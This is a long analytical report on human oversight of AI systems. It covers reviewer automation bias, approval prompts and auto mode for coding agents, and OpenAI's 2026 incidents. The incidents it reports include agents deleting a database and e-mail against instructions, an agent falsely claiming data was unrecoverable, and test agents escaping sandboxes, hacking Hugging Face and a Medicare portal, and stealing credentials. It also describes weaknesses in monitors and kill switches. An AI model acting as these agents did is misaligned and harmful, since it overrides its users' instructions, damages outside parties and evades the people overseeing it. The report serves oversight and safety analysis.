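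Review can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all refusals of medical care, and 950 are right. Reviewing every refusal would get care for 35 of the 50 patients who needed it, but would also approve 95 unnecessary treatments, so accuracy would still fall from 95% to 89%. If each wrong refusal did $10,000 worth of harm and each unnecessary treatment cost $1,000, however, review would prevent $350,000 of harm at a cost of $95,000. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, review would be worthwhile whenever a wrong refusal did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong approval.

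The opposite can also be true. If the 1,000 decisions were bans of people who seemed to be planning violence, the same reviewers would restore the accounts of 35 harmless users and 95 dangerous ones. A company should therefore decide how bad each error is before it decides who needs to review the case. Ideally, it would also ask people outside the company, since an insurer may consider a wrong refusal less serious than its patients would.

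### Explanations

A good remedy for automation bias has to help reviewers catch more errors without making them reject more correct decisions. Explaining to reviewers how the AI reached its answer has had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

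This may account for some of the contradictory results. A doctor can check a refusal in seconds if the explanation points to the sentence in the patient's file that it depends on, but a list of the factors that influenced a risk score may seem thorough and give the doctor nothing to verify. In the hiring and lending experiment, participants saw how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, but they still did not follow the fair model any more than the biased one.

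*AI Consilium* (2026) reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Researchers writing in *The Parliament Magazine* described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even after receiving an explanation of how it worked and using it for several rounds.

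Some evidence, however, favors explanations. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found that they helped radiologists sort images of suspicious breast lesions into benign and malignant. Only four radiologists took part, all from one institute, so this is a reason to test explanations in a particular setting rather than to assume they work everywhere.

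### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche also found that people use AI more appropriately when they form their own view first. Reviewers who have already recorded a decision at least notice when the AI's recommendation differs from it.

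But answering before seeing the AI's advice does not guarantee a better final decision. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first but then abandoned 38 correct judgements. Recchia and colleagues' participants also answered first. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

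Having reviewers commit to their own judgment first also takes longer, because they have to work through the case unaided. It makes most sense for infrequent, serious decisions made by people who know enough for their first view to be useful. It may add little if a reviewer's unaided guess is barely better than chance.

Recchia and colleagues tried a related method, showing half the participants the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This group did better when the chatbot was wrong. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but that difference could be due to chance.

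### More time and less effort

Reviewers cannot check much in a second or two per case, but those given more time do not necessarily catch more errors. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing an AI's answer. Those without further help were right 74% of the time, and those given AI-written suggestions on what to look up were right 73% of the time. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. Research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

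Time pressure had a narrower effect on the pathologists. They wrongly deferred to the AI about as often with a time limit as without one, but their errors were larger under time pressure. Extra time may therefore reduce the damage from a mistake even if it doesn't prevent it.

How people use their checking time also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked a coding agent's work on tasks with hidden defects. One task was to calculate a running total of a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. In 23 of 71 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work. These checks could miss a defect in how the program handled refunds, which entering a refund and looking at the total might reveal.

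Companies can also make it easier to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If a claims reviewer can accept an AI's refusal with one click but has to write three paragraphs to overturn it, the company is encouraging them to accept it. Requiring the same short reason for either choice would remove that difference, though reviewers would take longer to accept each AI decision.

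### Planted errors and rotation

Planted errors can measure how well people review. They might also keep reviewers alert over months of work, particularly if reviewers later learn which errors they missed, but none of the experiments described here tested this. The professionals in the hiring and lending study complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

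Too many planted errors could make the test misleading, because reviewers may behave differently when errors are common. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, designed an experiment around this problem, giving radiologists mammograms from women half of whom had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. A company that plants an error in every third case might likewise be testing how reviewers behave when they expect to find one. Planting errors less often would be more realistic, but the company would have to wait longer for a reliable result.

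Rotation, which means moving reviewers between tasks or giving them regular breaks from monitoring, has only indirect support. It could reduce the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described and the mental fatigue of searching images or text. Ziadeh and Knoche report that this fatigue can lead people to look only at what the AI has highlighted. But rotating people too often could leave the checking to uninformed reviewers. A company could find a suitable interval by planting similar errors early and late in a shift and comparing how many its reviewers catch.

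## Coding and personal agents: approval prompts, stop commands and undo

People who use AI agents often have to review the agent's actions themselves, one at a time. Coding agents write and run software, and personal agents handle things like e-mail and files. A bad decision by either kind can delete data within seconds. Unlike the doctors who signed Cigna's denials, these reviewers may be protecting their own files, so they have good reason to check carefully, but many still approve almost everything.

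### How an agent asks for permission

The software around an agent sorts the agent's actions into those it may take freely, those it may never take and those that need the user's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the software first blocks anything on a list of dangerous actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and asks the user about the rest. The lists are based on how much damage an action could do and whether it could be undone.

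Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and search files without asking. In manual mode, it needs approval for every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

*SemaClaw* (2026) presents a personal agent and explains how its approval requests work. The software pauses the agent just before it uses a tool and shows the user the tool's name, the details of the proposed action and the reason for it. The user can approve, refuse or change the action. If the user refuses, the agent receives a message saying so and has to work out what to do next.

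An approval prompt always gives the user time to stop an action, because the action waits until the user answers. It is much less certain that the user knows enough to answer well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only "Allow this action?", while others explain the risk or show a file before and after the proposed edit.

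Even a short, familiar command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A more useful prompt would describe the effect, for instance that the command will delete 340 files, 12 of which have no backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action.

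### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated engineering post. The company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

Either figure could describe careful users or careless ones, just as the Spanish police officers who followed 95% of Viogén's recommendations could have been either. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them for actions the user would not want. A careful user who refuses all 20, plus 10 harmless ones out of caution, approves 97% of the requests. So does a careless user who refuses 30 at random, but that user will probably catch at most one of the 20 unwanted actions.

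Some evidence suggests that users approve prompts out of habit. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse. Plans may need changes more often than single commands do, but practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study warns that software that learns from past approvals could treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust.

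The best evidence comes from an experiment with planted errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

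The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than people at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The decline during a session may be partly misleading, because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so account for more of the later ones. Even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would miss more than half. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the experiment measures only how often reviewers approve dangerous commands, not how often they reject safe ones.

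### Fewer prompts and automated checks

Many users switch approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. Because every report involved damage, these numbers do not show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

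Developers have tried to reduce prompts without giving up protection. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, though a plan may not show what a particular command will delete. Others run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent cannot reach anything important. Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to set up and stop being isolated once a task needs the internet or the rest of the computer.

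Anthropic's main answer is "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. It became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, except for users who had already chosen another mode. The agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project, because version control records each change to the code and usually lets the user check and undo it. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person.

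In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

The classifier did somewhat worse on mistakes that agents made in real work. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, is not permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The agent then had to try again, but the block rarely stopped the work.

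Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Auto mode seems to be a clear improvement for someone who approves everything, but Anthropic says it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each command carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users of auto mode also see less of what the agent is doing, so when the software prompts them, they may have lost the awareness that Bainbridge thought an operator needs before taking over.

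### The Replit agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from instructions in ordinary language. He had told the agent to freeze the code and make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

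Lemkin discovered the loss on 18 July. In his posts, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he first wondered whether Replit had deleted the database since his last session, which suggests that he was not watching when it happened. He had also not realised that his app's test and live versions shared a database. He therefore had no chance to override the deletion and could only try to reverse it.

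He then asked the agent whether he could get the data back. It told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function could not restore databases. Both claims were false. By 19 July Lemkin had used the rollback to recover the data, within about a day of noticing the loss. It is unclear how long the data had been missing before he noticed.

The Stack reported that Replit's documentation at the time said a rollback included database changes, so anyone who checked it would have known that recovery was possible. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge an agent's claim that recovery was impossible. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" deserves the same suspicion. It gave this explanation when Lemkin questioned it, and it had just been wrong about something much easier to check.

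The code freeze command failed because it was only a message in the chat, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. The agent still had full access to the database. On 20 July Lemkin complained publicly that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent changed the code again seconds later.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began separating test databases from live ones that weekend. It also announced a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

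### The OpenClaw agent and the deleted e-mail

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to sort her inbox and had told it to confirm before acting. On 23 February 2026 she posted that it had begun deleting her e-mail anyway. She saw the mistake happening but couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduces, show the agent running a command to trash nearly everything older than 15 February, except messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked it what was going on, then sent further messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails.

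Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a smaller inbox, where it worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the size of her real inbox triggered compaction. Compaction shortens a long conversation so that it fits within the amount of text a model can handle at once. If the shortened version left out her instruction to confirm, the agent no longer had that rule. The small inbox may never have triggered compaction, in which case she learned little from the tests about the risk with the large one.

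A simpler explanation is that OpenClaw may not have recognised her messages as stop commands. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised more phrases, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", which suggests that earlier versions had treated them as ordinary chat. The new version still required the phrase to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my e-mail" might not have worked either.

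It is unclear how long Yue took to stop the agent or how much e-mail she recovered. The command moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she had a good chance of restoring them.

Yue met most of the conditions for effective oversight. She was watching, understood the problem and had full authority over her own inbox, but she had no working way to intervene from where she was. Lemkin had no working way to intervene either, and he did not know that anything was wrong.

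### Controls outside the agent

Both users had written their most important rule into the conversation. An agent usually follows such instructions, but it can fail to do so because the conversation is long or the model makes a mistake. A rule is more reliable when other software enforces it, whatever the agent does.

The simplest safeguard is to limit the agent's permissions. If Yue's agent had been able to read and label e-mail but not delete it, the worst result would have been a badly labelled inbox. Replit now limits its agent in this way: it can view live data through a read-only copy, but can change only a separate test database. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

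This leaves the user with far fewer prompts, each about a change that matters. But the user can still approve a bad change, and a separate database does not protect anything else the agent can reach.

A stop control should also work without the agent's cooperation. A button that shuts down the agent's program does not depend on how a model interprets a message, and the user should be able to press it from any device. Users can often also revoke the agent's access to their e-mail in the provider's settings. However, a command the agent has already sent to another service may still go through.

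### Checkpoints and backups

Replit's agent automatically creates checkpoints as it works, which are saved copies of the project that the user can return to. According to Replit, going back to one restores the files, the test database and the agent's memory to their state at that checkpoint, but never changes the live database.

Replit keeps a continuous history of live data, for seven days by default, and users can restore the database to any second in that period. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's customer table at 2 pm and the owner notices at 5 pm. She can restore the database to one second before 2 pm, but this removes every order placed in the three hours since, so she would have to copy those orders elsewhere first to keep them. Replit warns that after a restore, users can go back further but not forward again.

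Previewing an older version before restoring it reduces that risk. Before Lemkin's incident, Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, had described a preview that opens a separate copy of the database as it was at the checkpoint. The user can then check that the missing records are there without changing the live database.

Backups cannot reverse effects outside the system. The table shows what usually remains after the best available remedy.

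| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a file | Restore the earlier version | Later work on the same file may be lost |
| Moving e-mail to the trash | Move it back before the provider erases it | Very little |
| Deleting live data | Restore a backup | New records may be missing |
| Making a payment | Ask the recipient or the bank to return it | The recipient may refuse or disappear |
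| Sending a message | Delete it or send a correction | Someone may already have read it |
| Disclosing a password | Change the password | An intruder may already have used it |
| Disclosing customers' addresses | Ask the recipients to delete them | Nobody can be sure that no copies exist |

The Daily Star describes another OpenClaw agent that sent more than 500 unwanted messages. Its owner could apologise, but restoring a checkpoint could not delete the messages from the recipients' phones. Approval prompts are therefore most useful before an agent sends messages, makes payments or discloses information, and least useful before a file edit that the user can undo with one click.

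### What a one-hour delay changes

Delayed deletion can make a deletion reversible for a limited time. The software hides the data or marks it for removal, then erases it after a waiting period. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days, during which the user can ask its support staff to recover it.

Suppose an agent orders the permanent deletion of 5,000 customer records, which takes two minutes. The software alerts the owner one minute after the order. Once she reads the alert, she needs five minutes to understand it and one minute to cancel the deletion. The time to harm is two minutes without a delay and 62 minutes with a one-hour delay. The table measures all times from the agent's order.

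| Where the owner is | Wait before she reads the alert | Total time to cancel | Immediate deletion | One-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At her desk | None | 7 minutes | Too late | In time |
| In a meeting | 25 minutes | 32 minutes | Too late | In time |
| Asleep | 8 hours | 8 hours 7 minutes | Too late | Too late |

The one-hour delay gives the owner time to stop the deletion. Without it, she would lose the records even if she saw the alert at once. An owner who is asleep might sleep through the hour, so the software could wait for her to confirm the deletion instead of going ahead automatically.

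An hour's delay would probably have been plenty for Yue, who was watching, as long as she could cancel without going through the agent. It might not have helped Lemkin, who found out about the deletion only afterwards. The delay has to match how often someone checks, and the software has to alert that person with a message that stands out from routine ones.

A delay gives people time to cancel some actions that they can't undo later. A mail program can hold a message for a minute after the user or agent sends it, and a bank can hold an unusual payment until the next day.

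Delays can also do harm when a deletion is urgent. If someone publishes a file of customers' addresses by mistake, an agent that waits an hour to delete it leaves the addresses public for that hour. The software should hide the file immediately and delay only the permanent erasure.

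## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: harm discovered days or months later

Yue and Lemkin each had one agent to watch, but AI companies run so many agents when they train and test models that staff can't follow them all. They depend on automatic alerts to learn that an agent has done damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the Australian government and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to discover the attack on Hugging Face and almost two months to discover the Australian break-in. In September, a new monitoring system detected another agent within minutes, but staff needed about two and a half hours to stop it.

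### Nine days to connect two investigations

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but some reached the internet and looked for the answers on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They then ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

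Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and cut off the intruders on 13 July, about two days after they got in, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

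On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, where agents in later test runs were breaking into the company's own infrastructure. While investigating those break-ins, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On 21 July OpenAI publicly disclosed that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

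OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if its agents had not set off an alarm elsewhere a week later. Hugging Face could perhaps have traced the server name itself, but it is unclear when the company found the name.

The delay left OpenAI exposed. In one of the runs on 19 July, agents regained administrator access to an OpenAI server using material that earlier agents had left there. The delay did not prolong the attack on Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out.

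### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. On 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through a shared server. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

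The third warning came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage on that server. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

In each case a person saw the problem, and in June and July staff on duty investigated it. As with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, the failure came after the problem was detected. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have ordered a longer halt, did not know about the message board in early July, or did not see why it mattered, although the responders of 27 June had already identified it.

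Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, because later runs carried it out and their agents had found a new way out of their environment. Suspending all such tests until someone understood why agents kept getting out would have been much more likely to prevent it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Outsiders have not examined these decisions closely. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the three warnings or the company's response from 19 July onwards, for which the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report.

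### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The same report gives precise times for the day of the alert.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises the alert | |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a challenge from their assigned test | 5 hours 31 minutes |
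| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

If staff had stopped the runs within two hours, the agents could not have read the secrets. These included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and an intruder could in principle use those credentials to interfere with later warnings. OpenAI does not report when a person first opened the alert, so most of the five and a half hours could have passed before anyone looked at it or while staff decided what to do. More staff on call would shorten the wait for review, and clearer rules on when to stop a run would speed up the decision.

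OpenAI took much longer to stop everything. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. It then found another version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI is developing a tool to find and stop tests across the company.

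### The Medicare portal: almost 83 days

Between about 4 and 5 am eastern Australian time on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November.

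OpenAI had a record of what the agent did, but its security team took up to 54 days to document the break-in, which it had done by 12 August. The team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which OpenAI began after the attack on Hugging Face. At one minute each, a billion runs would keep about 9,300 full-time reviewers busy for a year, so software has to choose which ones people see. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning had concentrated on agents that its employees used for coding, not on research runs like these.

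After finding the break-in, OpenAI waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2:42 am on 10 September, just under 83 days after the break-in, it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The commonly reported figure of 84 days comes from counting from 18 June, the US date of the break-in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the e-mail.

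Nobody at the agency noticed the e-mail for almost 36 hours. Staff found it in what is described in the documents as a "daily sweep" of the inbox, but a daily sweep should have found it within 24 hours. They began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the e-mail arrived.

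OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept any access. The known harm is therefore small, but the portal had a weakness that others could have exploited. OpenAI knew about it for 29 days before the people who could repair it did. A company may reasonably want to check its facts before alarming a government, but a short warning in August would have let the agency start its own checks.

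### The admission to parliament

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He added that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

Kwon said OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers because staff saw the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This explains why OpenAI chose that inbox better than why it waited a month. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Services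 Australia depended on OpenAI for its first warning, whereas Hugging Face detected its own intruders and could protect itself before it knew who they were.

Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to disclose such incidents. A useful law would need to set a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident. It would also need to specify who must receive the notice, because a deadline alone would not have prevented the e-mail from sitting in a public inbox.

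### 20 September: a fast alert and a slow stop

By September OpenAI had new monitoring in place. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to work without access to the live internet sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

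The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. The response took about 2 hours 50 minutes from the agent's first contact with the chatbot, and nearly 90% of that time passed after a person had started looking into it.

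Staff may have shown automation bias by taking the missing automatic stop as a sign that the case was not serious. The manual stop worked once someone used it, although TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the problem in its headline as a failed "kill switch".

Containing an incident within about an hour of detecting it would have been a realistic target. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during its evaluations of OpenAI models. According to OpenAI's account of incidents at outside testers, the institute contained the activity within roughly an hour. The comparison is rough because the institute probably had far fewer runs to oversee than OpenAI did.

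OpenAI also found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some, the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, which led to the mistaken conclusion that it had never reached an outside service. The 15-minute alert therefore doesn't show how quickly the system usually detects such behaviour.

The table compares the delays, counted from the agents' first access to internal data or, in September, to the chatbot.

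| Delay until | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed | About 2 days (Hugging Face), 8 days (OpenAI's alert about other activity) | Up to 54 days | 15 minutes for the alert, 18 for a person |
| Someone identified the source | 9 days | Up to 54 days | Known from the alert |
| Someone contained it | About 2 days (Hugging Face cut access), over 8 days (OpenAI began stopping runs) | No live response; the agency was working on the portal by day 87 | About 2 hours 50 minutes |
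| Those affected knew | About 2 days for the attack, 9 days for its source | Almost 83 days, plus 36 hours before anyone read the e-mail | Public reports within a week |

### Who now watches the agents

In August OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the sequence of the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

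OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system identifying a concern. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last rule now makes doubt a reason for staff to pause a run. In June, the run continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. The new rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that disruption falls on OpenAI, whereas a missed attack can harm people outside the company.

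On 20 September, staff took about two hours longer than this rule allows. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening. In August it had said that it was working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond, and that it would define who may pause or end a run. The confusion in September suggests that those changes matter at least as much as better detection.

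Staff could meet the new targets and still respond too late once an attack has begun. The targets allow up to an hour for notification and judgement together. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, agents uploaded the file that gave them their first access to Hugging Face's internal data. By 05:04, 29 minutes later, they had shared Hugging Face credentials with other agents. To respond in time, staff would need a warning from earlier in the agents' activity.

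OpenAI says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had been behaving suspiciously since 8 July. But OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what this attack looked like, so the claim is weaker evidence than detecting a new kind of attack would be. Staff would also have had to act on the alert.

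OpenAI is adding regular automated tests of whether its controls detect problems. To cover what went wrong in September, it would also need unannounced drills that measure how long staff take to stop a run.

### The pauses and what came after

OpenAI has paused training twice since the attack on Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. After the 20 September incident, it permanently stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, relaying NBC News, reported that OpenAI decided on the second pause hours after disclosing unwanted agent activity on US government websites. OpenAI's report gives the 20 September incident as the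 reason.

OpenAI ended its second pause on 1 October, resuming training and internal use after what it counts as 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It didn't announce this until 23 October, so the public had no official confirmation for three weeks.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found new weaknesses, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI has also barred internet access for frontier training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited because the agents in July had spent a long time on difficult routes.

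On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A monitoring system could miss hundreds of actions and still have excellent response times for the alerts it raises.

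Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now tells affected organisations sooner. Kwon testified that the company had alerted the government of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours, compared with almost 83 days for Medicare. This is one case reported by the company, and it is unclear whether the 48 hours began when the agent acted or when the action was discovered.

OpenAI had notified dozens of other organisations of past incidents by late September and more than 100 by 23 October. Its review goes back to November 2025, so some could receive their first warning about a year after an agent entered their systems. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of its own records and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.
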